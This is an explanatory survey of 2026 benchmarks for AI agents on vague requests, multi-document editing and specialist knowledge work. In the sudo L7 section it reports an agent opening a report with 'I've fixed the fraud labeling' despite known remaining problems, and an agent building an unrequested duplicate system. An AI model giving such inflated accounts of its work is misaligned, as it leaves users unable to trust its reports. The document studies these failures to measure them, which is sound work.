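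On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 had an Ask-F1 of 29.9%. It solved 69.1% of the tasks when it had all the information and 9.4% when it had to ask for the missing pieces. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solve rate on the same tasks fell from 84.7% to 5.3%. Opus 4.6 did better on the database tasks, where its solve rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3%.

The benchmark's rules exaggerate the fall, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an even chance of noticing each of four gaps, independently of the others, would notice all four in only one run out of 16 on average. Trinh and colleagues also rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess, whereas many gaps at work are easier to fill. The recall figures are a better guide to the agents' judgement, and on the software tasks every model resolved fewer than 40% of the gaps.

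An agent that misses a gap in a request usually guesses without saying so. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous coding instructions, identifies silent assumption as the most common failure when the agent has a single turn. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" some data may assume it should delete every row with a missing value.

Training can improve how well an agent decides whether to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar question rates differed widely in accuracy, so asking often is not good evidence of judgement.

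### Does ambiguity change which agent is best?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agents that did best on clear tasks also did best on vague ones. If they did, a buyer could still use ordinary benchmark rankings to choose between them. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses on 48 practical computer tasks, 28 of them from Terminal-Bench. They first gave complete instructions, then made the goal, the context or the restrictions vague or left them out. For example, they changed a request for an exact line count into a request for a suitable summary.

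The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when the instructions were complete and 12.5% when the goal was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the vague and incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first on those versions, averaging 24.8% compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

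This supports the strong form of the critics' argument, since a buyer who relied on the results for clear tasks would have chosen the wrong model for vague ones. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could score as a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how the models would have scored if every agent that asked had received complete instructions, and the average ranking stayed the same.

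The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked for clarification. In NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with vague or incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A model's apparent reluctance to ask may therefore come partly from its harness.

These experiments mostly restore only one kind of subjectivity, the user's unstated intention. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single unambiguous answer. Li and colleagues left out design work that they couldn't judge objectively, and Pu and colleagues set aside requests with several valid readings. These restrictions were reasonable because the researchers needed to know which answer was right. However, a high score on these tests is weak evidence of good judgement on choices where competent people differ.

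### How *sudo L7* grades judgement

*sudo L7* grades more of what an experienced engineer does with a vague request. Its maker, Surge AI, sells training and evaluation data. The benchmark has 60 tasks by senior software engineers, and 38 of them use private code from three companies. The requests resemble what a colleague might write, such as "Make this faster". The right response may be a code change, a review, a plan or an explanation of why the obvious solution would cause trouble. Ten requests rest on a false premise that the agent should challenge.

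Each task has a rubric that the agent never sees. The median rubric has 22 criteria, and the benchmark has 1,287 in total. Each criterion has one or more of the eight labels below, which describe kinds of behaviour and which Surge AI calls dimensions. A criterion with two labels counts in two rows.

| Dimension | What the agent should do | Criteria | Gating criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional correctness | Make the requested software work | 391 | 171 |
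| Engineering craft | Design a solution that is secure, maintainable and suited to the system | 271 | 53 |
| Verification | Check its work, including unusual cases | 255 | 58 |
| Thought partnership | Question flawed assumptions and point out unstated risks | 182 | 51 |
| Communication | Explain its decisions and what remains unsolved | 160 | 35 |
| Practical judgement | Reuse what exists and avoid needless complexity | 106 | 14 |
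| Persistence | Recover from setbacks and seek clarification when necessary | 104 | 22 |
| Truthful reporting | Report accurately what it did and checked | 90 | 66 |

Surge AI made up a request to illustrate the format without revealing a real task. It concerns a server that receives messages from a company's partners. When the server fails to process a message, it returns an error and the partner sends the message again. The user wants the server to report success every time so that the partners stop resending. An agent that does exactly this could permanently lose some of the company's messages. The agent meets the criterion if it keeps a copy of failed messages, prevents the loss in some other way or warns the user about it.

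An AI model, GPT-6 Sol, grades the agent's work. It reads the record of everything the agent did, inspects and runs the code, and judges each criterion separately. It treats test results as evidence, but they don't decide the score. In a study of three other candidate graders, each agreed with a software engineer about as often as a second engineer did.

Surge AI also assigns a severity to every criterion except those for extra credit. An attempt passes only if it fully meets all the criteria at the two highest levels, "crux" and "critical". It can miss lesser criteria and still pass. There are 374 crux and critical criteria in total.

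Of the 374 gating criteria, 203 (54%) do not concern functional correctness. Most of these cover whether the agent checks its work, questions the request, explains its decisions, reports honestly or persists, and 55 of the 60 tasks include at least one such criterion.

### Hazards and needless work

*sudo L7* calls a task a hazard case when doing exactly what the user asked would cause harm the user hasn't foreseen. In one case, a user asks the agent to fix a typo in a file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers from written descriptions. The fix takes one line, but deploying the corrected file could replace the load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers. A good agent notices this and warns the user before anyone deploys the change.

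A restraint case tests whether the agent avoids doing more than the user needs. A user of a charitable-giving app wanted people to be able to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure and wrote 267 tests, all of which passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the code that did it. The company would now have two systems for the same job. The rubric rewards an agent that points to the existing feature and asks what the user needs.

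A test that checks only the requested behaviour would miss both problems, because the typing error is gone and donations can be split. A benchmark needs cases that test for missed hazards and cases that test for needless work, since an agent could do well on the first by being suspicious of everything and on the second by never looking beyond the request.

It isn't clear whether the same weakness causes both kinds of failure. An agent that accepts requests without examining them might both miss a hazard and build a feature that already exists. Alternatively, making an agent more alert to hazards might lead it to invent problems. Surge AI has not published the per-task results that could settle this.

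### Results and limits

On the leaderboard of 13 November 2026, each of 19 models had made three attempts at every task.

| Rank | Model | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 52.2% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.1% |
| 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.9% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.2% |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra | 31.1% |
| 7 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 18.9% |
| 8 (tie) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max | 16.7% |
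| 10 (tie) | Muse Wonder 1.0, Gemini 4 Argon | 16.1% |
| 12–19 | Eight other models | 9.4% to 15.6% |

With only 60 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of 7 to 13 points, depending on how similar a model's three attempts at a task are. The order of the top three models could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the models ranked seventh and below is too large for that.

Surge AI's comparison of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 suggests that an agent can do more work and still fail. In one task, the user wanted trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Opus repaired more labels than Sonnet but failed the task. It began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling", although it had identified remaining problems. Sonnet's report described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added to expose the remaining problems, and what it couldn't fix without the actual data.

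These results also give some support to the claim that ordinary coding scores can mislead a buyer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly the same on DeepSWE but 15 points apart on *sudo L7*. Chance could explain that gap under the most cautious assumptions about the margin of error, but not under the most favourable ones. The two models also ran in different harnesses, which may account for part of the gap.

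One limit on what *sudo L7*'s pass rates mean is that nobody answers the agent's questions during an attempt. The agent can ask only in its final report, which ends the attempt. The benchmark can therefore reward an agent for recognising that it needs to ask, but can't show whether it would use the answer well, which *SWE-Clar* does test.

Every task started from a case where a leading model had failed. Surge AI then ran several agents on each task to check that it was difficult for more than one of them. Because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, Fable 5.2's pass rate of 52.2% doesn't mean that it would mishandle nearly half of an engineer's ordinary requests.

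*sudo L7* also leaves limited room for competent people to differ. Its criteria can allow several solutions, as with the lost messages, but each task's author and a reviewer decide in advance which outcomes are acceptable, and a more senior reviewer settles any disagreement. An agent could still fail for making a choice they ruled out, even if another experienced engineer might defend it.

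## Keeping many documents consistent

A clear instruction can be hard to carry out if the facts it affects appear in several documents. A request to move a school trip to Friday is easy to understand, but someone may forget to update the kitchen's lunch order.

Coding agents constantly face a version of this problem, because changing one file of a program often requires changing others. But programmers have tools that find many of the mismatches automatically, and someone working on a contract, a spreadsheet and a memo does not.

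### Why mismatches are easier to find in code

Suppose one file of the bill-splitting program calculates the shares and three other files use the result. A programmer changes the calculation to also require the name of the diner who pays the odd cent, but updates only two of the three files. In many languages the compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, would stop and report the line in the third file that no longer fits. Python programmers can get a similar warning from a type checker, which compares each use of a function with its definition. Without either check, a test that runs the forgotten code would probably crash.

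Such tools can follow a name from file to file because programming languages have strict rules about names, but they miss inconsistencies that break no rule. If one file sets the sales tax at 8% and another at 9%, both are valid code, and only a well-chosen test would reveal the difference.

Office software has a few built-in checks. A spreadsheet recalculates a total when a linked cell changes, but a memo that quotes the old total does not update. A spell checker would not have flagged the investment reports in *AlphaEval* that gave two different sizes for the same market. To catch that error, a reader has to realise that the two figures describe the same thing.

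A software project's existing tests often fail when a change breaks another file, so the designer of a coding benchmark already has many consistency checks. For office documents, the designer has to write a check for each fact that should agree. A coding agent can also run the compiler or the visible tests partway through a task and fix the errors they report, so its score partly reflects help that it would not have when editing a contract.

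Work across several documents involves three tasks:

- **Finding the relevant document.** A teacher has to discover that the coach booking is in a folder called "Transport".
- **Reconciling sources that conflict.** If the class register lists 44 pupils and the coach booking 42, the teacher has to work out which is right, or ask.
- **Carrying a change through every file it affects.** The letter, the booking and the lunch order all need the new date, and everything else in them should stay the same.

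An agent may do one of these well and another badly. A good search tool will find both the register and the booking, but it won't show which number is right. Deciding that can take specialist knowledge, as it does when tax records conflict.

### How repeated editing damages a document

An agent that carries a change through a set of files must leave the rest of their contents intact. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests this ability with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark released in April that covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

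The benchmark has 310 work environments, about six per field. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), five to ten editing tasks, and some distractor files, which cover the same subject but aren't needed for any of the tasks.

Every editing task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one environment, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into one file per expense type. In a fresh session, it then merges them back into a single list in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

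If *s*₀ is the original document and *M* is the model, one round trip produces

*s*₁ = *M*(*M*(*s*₀, forward instruction), reverse instruction).

The next round trip starts from *s*₁ and uses a different pair of instructions. Each instruction counts as one interaction, so *k* interactions make *n* = *k*/2 round trips. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*₀, *s*ₙ),

where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, which the researchers report as a percentage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program to calculate it for each field. The one for recipes gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

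The main experiment ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The table shows six of them.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

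The top three models, which were among the best available at the time, lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. All 19 models averaged 50%.

A model's result after one round trip doesn't reliably predict its result after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten. Extrapolating from one model's early losses doesn't work either. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had lost the same share of what remained on every trip, it would have kept only about 56% (0.943¹⁰) after ten.

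One likely reason is that the damage is uneven. If half the documents lost 11.4% of their remaining content in every round trip and the other half lost nothing, documents would again retain an average of 94.3% of their content after one round trip, but about 65% after ten, because half of them would still be intact.

The individual runs fit this explanation. In 55% of GPT-5.4's runs, at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more. These drops account for 81% of the model's total losses. Someone who checked the first few edits could therefore find nothing wrong, stop checking and miss a serious error later. The errors can also be hard to spot, because the strongest models mostly altered content incorrectly, whereas weaker models mostly deleted it.

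### Why Python was the exception

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after ten round trips. Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

The models had no tools in this experiment, so they preserved the Python files because they were better at handling Python, not because they could run the code and fix what broke. Laban and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models do best in fields where a program can check their answers, because developers can use such checks in training.

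This result supports the critics of coding benchmarks. Only two models fell short in Python, so at least one of the three weakest models met the standard there, even though none of the three kept more than 19.2% of the content on average across all fields. A buyer who tested the models only on Python files would have learned almost nothing about how they handle recipes or accounts. However, preserving one short Python file is much easier than fixing a bug in a large repository, so the experiment doesn't show that SWE-bench scores are equally uninformative.

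### Tools, distractors and longer documents

The researchers varied the conditions for a few models. These are the scores for GPT-5.4.

| Condition | After 1 round trip | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

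Distractor files made little difference at first, but after ten round trips they had lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than six points. A test with a single edit would have missed most of that harm, and most of the harm from longer documents too. Both matter at work, where folders are full of irrelevant files and many documents run to more than 10,000 tokens.

More surprisingly, tools didn't help. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a harness that let them read files, write files and run code, and all four did worse with it, by about six points on average. The models had to take in two to five times as much text, and they usually rewrote files themselves instead of writing a program to make the change. GPT-5.4 used code more than the older models and lost only about three points. The researchers describe their harness as basic, so agents such as Claude Code and Codex might do better.

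DELEGATE-52 measures whether a document stays intact through editing, which is only part of keeping several documents consistent. Some tasks split a document into several files, but all the content comes from one source. The model never has to search a large archive or decide which of two conflicting documents is right. It also never makes a change that is meant to last, such as a new date that has to appear in three places.

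The score can also overstate how well a model did, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues used another model to check a sample of 12,409 edits and found that about one in six carried out only part of the instruction.

The newest model in the experiment, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, scored 14.7%. Given such fast progress, models released in late 2026 may well damage documents much less.

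### Finding answers in a large collection

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) identifies the number of files as the main difficulty. The researchers work at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, with one person playing the client. They sent emails, built spreadsheets and wrote reports, producing an average of 166 files per project.

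The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete using those files. One task requires a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. The agent has to take the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings from a set of annual accounts with a particular date. It can use the project's mail, chat, calendar and documents, but it can't search the web or ask anyone for help.

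Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. A model grader applies the rubric, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 judgements. Every agent attempted every task eight times. These were the four best agents in January 2026.

| Model | Attempts that passed | Tasks passed at least once in eight attempts | Tasks passed all eight times | Attempts that met no criteria |
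| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 46.6% |

According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Mercor's public leaderboard has since switched to the maximum reasoning effort and a newer version of the project software. Later scores there may be higher partly because of these changes.

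The most common result was complete failure, partly because 92 of the tasks have only one criterion. In about another third of attempts, the agents met some criteria and missed others. Vidgen and colleagues count these outcomes but don't trace their causes. In a TechCrunch interview republished by BusinessGhana, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the models struggled most to track down information scattered across places such as chat messages and shared drives.

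*APEX-Agents* mainly tests whether agents can find and combine information. An agent can complete 422 of the 480 tasks by sending a message, and only 19 require it to edit an existing file. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can carry a change through a set of documents. The three best agents scored about five to seven points lower when they had to produce or edit a file.

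### How much of the difficulty is finding the right page?

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data software company Databricks, directly measured how much having to search for information hurts agents' performance. The researchers wrote 133 questions about almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins, which contain 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. They gave agents either the whole collection or just the pages that contained the answer. They also compared the original PDFs, many of which are scans, with a version that Databricks' own software had converted into structured text.

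To answer one question, the agent has to find the inflation-adjusted difference between US defence spending in 1940 and 1953. It must add up monthly figures from two bulletins and find a price index on the web. Only an exact match counts as correct. The table shows the results from March 2026.

| Model | All bulletins, PDF | Right pages, PDF | All bulletins, converted text | Right pages, converted text |
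| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 60.9% | 54.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 54.9% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 46.6% |

With the PDF files, giving agents the right pages raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points, so a substantial part of the difficulty is finding those pages. Even with the right pages in a readable format, the best agent got about a third of the questions wrong. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong statistical formula.

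The researchers also removed 113 questions that two earlier agents both answered correctly, so these scores understate how well agents would do on ordinary questions about the same bulletins. The collection is huge, but only 11% of the questions need figures from three or more bulletins.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar collection in October. Its 70 questions concern 1,435 scanned Treasury publications, which agents had to find in a copy of the Dropbox file-sharing service. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly in 64.8% of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 51.4%. The weakest of the ten agents, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 16.7%. These scores aren't comparable with those from *OfficeQA Pro* because the questions and most of the documents differ.

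The agents usually found the right file quickly. Their most common mistake was misreading a digit. In one task, they had to report the balance of a set of unemployment funds in 1945. The correct figure is 6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is faint in the scan and looks like a 6. Of 30 attempts, 11 gave the correct figure and 16 put a 6 in place of the 8.

Other figures on the page settle the matter. It lists receipts of 9,010,689,947.62 and withdrawals of 2,331,391,540.17, and subtracting the withdrawals from the receipts gives the figure with an 8. An accountant would recognise this as a routine check. It catches errors in the table roughly as a compiler catches errors in a program, but someone has to think of running it.

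Eight of the ten agents did at least as well on the 20 questions that drew on two to five documents as on the 50 that needed only one. The two groups may differ in other ways, but involving several files isn't enough to make a benchmark a hard test of consistency.

The results also give the critics some support. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost the same on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but Opus led by 28 points here. However, the two models ran in different harnesses, and reading blurry scans has little to do with coding or consistency.

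An agent in either Treasury benchmark submits only a final number. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) examines the defence-spending question and concludes that a correct answer is evidence of accurate numerical analysis of Treasury records. A correct answer doesn't show that the agent could produce what an analyst would normally submit, such as a memo with a table of sources that a colleague could check.

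### Grading the files an agent leaves behind

The office part of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* is closer to that kind of work. It has 50 tasks, and the grading covers all the files the agent leaves in its workspace, so a well-written summary loses points if the agent didn't update the spreadsheet it describes.

In one task, the agent receives a list of hospital wards, a log of admissions and a table of rules about which beds count as available. It has to produce a workbook with one sheet showing how full each type of bed was and another summarising the figures by ward. To do this, it must match ward names across the three files, apply the right rules and make sure the two sheets agree.

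A program checks facts such as figures, file formats and relations between files, and a model grader judges qualities that a program can't easily check. If *R* is the share of the program's checks that pass, *J* is the share of the model grader's criteria that the work meets, and *w* is a weight between 0.70 and 0.95 set for each task, then

score = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*J*.

Suppose a submission passes 18 of 20 program checks and meets three of the model grader's five criteria, and *w* is 0.8. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Even with this score, the hospital couldn't use the workbook if one of the two checks failed because the summary contradicts the detailed figures. Like the partial-credit scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE, this score isn't the share of tasks completed.

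Tencent's researchers tested seven models in two harnesses in July 2026. The table shows the models' office scores next to their scores on the suite's 80 coding tasks.

| Model | Coding, CodeBuddy Code | Office, CodeBuddy Code | Coding, Claude Code | Office, Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 82.4 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.5 | 79.6 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
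| HY-3 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 80.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 60.1 | 78.3 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.9 | 79.1 | 64.6 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.7 | 77.5 | 61.9 | 77.5 |

The researchers warn against comparing coding scores with office scores because the grading differs, but the rankings are informative. In CodeBuddy Code, Tencent's own harness, Opus 4.8 ranked first in both coding and office work, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last in both, and no model moved more than two places. The rankings matched less closely in Claude Code, where GPT-5.5 ranked third in coding but first in office work, and MiniMax-M3 ranked fourth in coding but last in office work.

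This is evidence against the strong form of the critics' argument. In either harness, the best coding model was also the best or second-best office model. The size of a coding lead was a much poorer guide to the office results. In CodeBuddy Code, Tencent's own model, HY-3, was 11.5 points behind Opus 4.8 in coding but only 0.3 points behind in office work. With 50 office tasks and such small gaps, some of the order is probably due to chance.

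Tasks that involved more reconciling and updating were harder. Average scores in CodeBuddy Code fell from 84.6 on easy tasks to 73.1 on hard ones. In a hard task, an agent may have to compare several sources, update a second record to match the main document, and avoid changing anything it shouldn't. When the researchers inspected some of the low-scoring work, they repeatedly found related files that disagreed, records with no clear source, files that other software couldn't read, and work the agent hadn't checked before submitting. They don't report how common each fault was.

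Of the three cross-document tasks, these benchmarks test reconciling conflicting sources least directly. The Treasury often revised its statistics in later publications, but both Treasury benchmarks have a rule that the latest figure is correct. In seven *TreasuryQA Bench* tasks, a printed figure disagrees with the totals in its own table, and the answer follows the totals. Some *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* tasks require the agent to leave a conflict unresolved when the files don't show which source is right.

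Hua and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report should state whether its materials include conflicting or outdated sources, and whether the agent had to find the relevant sources itself. Designers who want to test reconciliation can also plant contradictions in the files, so they know exactly what the agent should notice.

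## Specialised knowledge that the task does not supply

A careful reader can spot a contradiction between two documents, but nothing in a landlord's request for a three-month deposit shows that the law may forbid it. Whoever drafts the agreement has to know about the law already, or know enough to check.

Coding benchmarks seldom require outside knowledge of this kind. Models can learn a great deal about programming practice from the code, manuals, worked examples and answers that programmers have published over decades. The repository supplies most of the rest. An agent repairing the bill-splitting program can read how the program stores money and what happens when there are no diners. Benchmark designers also remove many of the remaining gaps in knowledge. ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, excludes tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the repository.

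The range of subjects is narrow too. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) divided professional computer work into 55 fields, matched existing benchmarks to them, and found that SWE-bench covered five.

Outside knowledge matters more in a large company's software than in a single public project. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, considers organisations whose work spans many repositories and several languages, and whose access rules prevent any one account from seeing everything. Jarmak treats transfer from a public single-repository benchmark to such a codebase as an assumption to test.

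### Three ways to lack knowledge

Suppose local law caps deposits at five weeks' rent. An agent that doesn't know about the cap will write three months' rent into the tenancy agreement. Another could state the cap correctly if asked, yet fail to apply it when drafting. A third might get the law right and still produce an agreement that the letting agency can't use. Everyone in the office knows that the agency never takes deposits from student nurses, whose hospital guarantees their rent, but nobody has written this down.

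The finished agreement may not show what went wrong, but a researcher can find out by asking the agent about the rule and then repeating the task with the rule included.

| Failure | Asked directly about the rule | Given the rule with the task | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing a rule | Answers wrongly | Succeeds | Training, or a search of public sources |
| Knowing a rule but not seeing that it applies | Answers correctly | Succeeds | Practice in spotting such cases, or a checklist |
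| Lacking an organisation's unwritten practice | Can only guess | Succeeds | Access to the organisation's records, or a colleague to ask |

If an agent fails even when given the rule it needs, the cause is something other than missing knowledge, perhaps an arithmetic error. Benchmark scores usually reflect only the finished work, so they don't show why an agent failed. The agents in *AlphaEval* that confused a protocol deviation with a protocol violation may not have known the definitions, or may have known them but not applied them.

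### A deadline the client didn't ask about

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a family of benchmarks for professional work. *DAYJOB: Tax*, released in October, includes a case where the cause of the failure is fairly clear.

Anna, a client, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement.

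The same rule also sets a deadline. If Anna sells in October 2026, the five years begin in October 2021. Assuming she lived there from then until she moved out, she has about 34 months of residence in that period and needs 24. If she sells in January 2027, she has about 31. Each further month of delay removes another, and after August 2027 she falls short. If a buyer pulled out and the sale was delayed past that point, she could lose the whole exclusion without knowing there was a deadline.

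OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five. Astra had applied the residence rule correctly to both dates, so it evidently had the rule available, but it did not connect the rule to a question Anna hadn't asked. A hidden test that checked only the answer to her question would have passed Astra's advice.

Astra had good reason to warn the client about the January 2027 deadline, because a lot of money is at stake and the warning would take one sentence. One could still defend the answer, since the deadline falls seven months after the planned sale and some advisers might not mention one that far off.

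Opus has similar lapses. When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge AI describes this as a plan built on an unverified assumption.

The benchmark has 50 environments in eight areas of tax practice, including partnerships, estates and international tax. Each contains a client's request and supporting records, and the agent has to produce a tax return, working papers, a review or written advice. The environments contain 1,789 files, with a median of 30 per environment and a maximum of 123. In one environment, the owner of a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews working in five states. The agent has to find the log and know that work in another state can create a tax obligation there.

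Tax specialists wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, which cover calculations, evidence, important issues and the finished document. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. These figures are consistent with five attempts at each task, which would make Sonnet's lead over Opus four attempts out of 250.

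Agents can get most of the work right and still have a pass rate near 10%, because strict grading lowers pass rates here as it does on HiL-Bench. If a task has 40 criteria and allows up to two misses, an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 22% of the time. The criteria also cover much besides knowledge, so the scores measure how seldom agents produce complete tax work without isolating how often missing knowledge caused a failure.

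### Law, medicine and finance

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can look up legal rules they don't know, as lawyers can. Most earlier legal benchmarks pose a question and grade a single reply, but this one requires the agent to find legal authorities, check them and combine them into a finished answer. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continued training of language models that uses the benchmark, reports that practising lawyers wrote and reviewed each of the 413 questions and that the agent has up to three hours to search case law and the web.

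Each question has a rubric of one to 31 required items, averaging about nine. An answer that misses any item scores zero, because a partly correct legal answer can sound convincing while omitting a critical point. A separate score gives partial credit.

Search tools can help an agent find a rule it doesn't know, but they help less when it doesn't suspect the rule exists, because it won't search for it. An agent that does search may also misreport what it finds. *Legal Research Bench* cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries.

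Snorkel AI, a data company, has a separate benchmark called SnorkelLegal, in which agents must handle evidence, procedure and legal authority. The company's results page *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists the top three scores as 46.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, 40.7% for Grok 4.6 and 38.3% for Muse Wonder.

The medical results look much better. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks drawn from about 15,000 conversations between doctors and an AI model. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, the doctors came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. Doctors also wrote a rubric for each case. Doctors' own answers averaged 43.7%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 63.4% for the model of that name and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.

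The gap between physicians' and models' scores is only a rough guide. OpenAI adjusted its figures for answer length but may not have adjusted the physicians' score, and one of its own models did the grading. Answers also earn partial credit, so one can score well and still miss something critical, as on *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*.

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three models from the first half of 2026 on five difficult cases written by clinicians. Depending on the model, answers met 32% to 42% of the most heavily weighted criteria but 80% to 90% of the least important ones. Five cases are far too few to establish how common this pattern is, and the critical criteria may simply be harder to meet. But the result is a good reason to report critical criteria separately.

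In finance, *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) introduces GAUGE, a benchmark in which agents value companies and build the supporting financial models. To check whether it measures professional ability, the researchers gave the tasks to 55 people, each of whom completed up to three. They had the same materials as the agents, no internet access and no time limit.

| Group | Score on completed attempts | Score with unfinished attempts counted as zero | Time per attempt |
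| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 88.3 | 200 minutes |
| 18 junior analysts | 69.9 | 66.0 | 243 minutes |
| 25 finance students | 53.1 | 43.2 | 273 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 20 minutes |

Fable 5 worked at least ten times as fast as the people but scored about as well as a student who finished the task. Among the people, senior analysts beat juniors by about seven points on the mechanical part of the work and by about 30 points on the part that requires judgement. Most juniors presumably know the standard valuation formulas, so experience seems to add something closer to knowing when and how to apply them.

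More recent models still struggle with financial models in spreadsheets. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks written by experts, and the highest score on Snorkel AI's page is 15.8%, for Astra running in Codex. Astra scored 7.9% in ChatGPT, so the harness may matter as much here as the model's knowledge of finance. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, likewise found that an agent's tools affected its performance as much as the underlying model did.

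### Can a program check expert work?

All these benchmarks except GAUGE rely at least partly on written criteria, and critics sometimes argue that no program could do the grading. *Agents' Last Exam* is a good test of this claim because its designers tried to use programs to grade expert work wherever they could.

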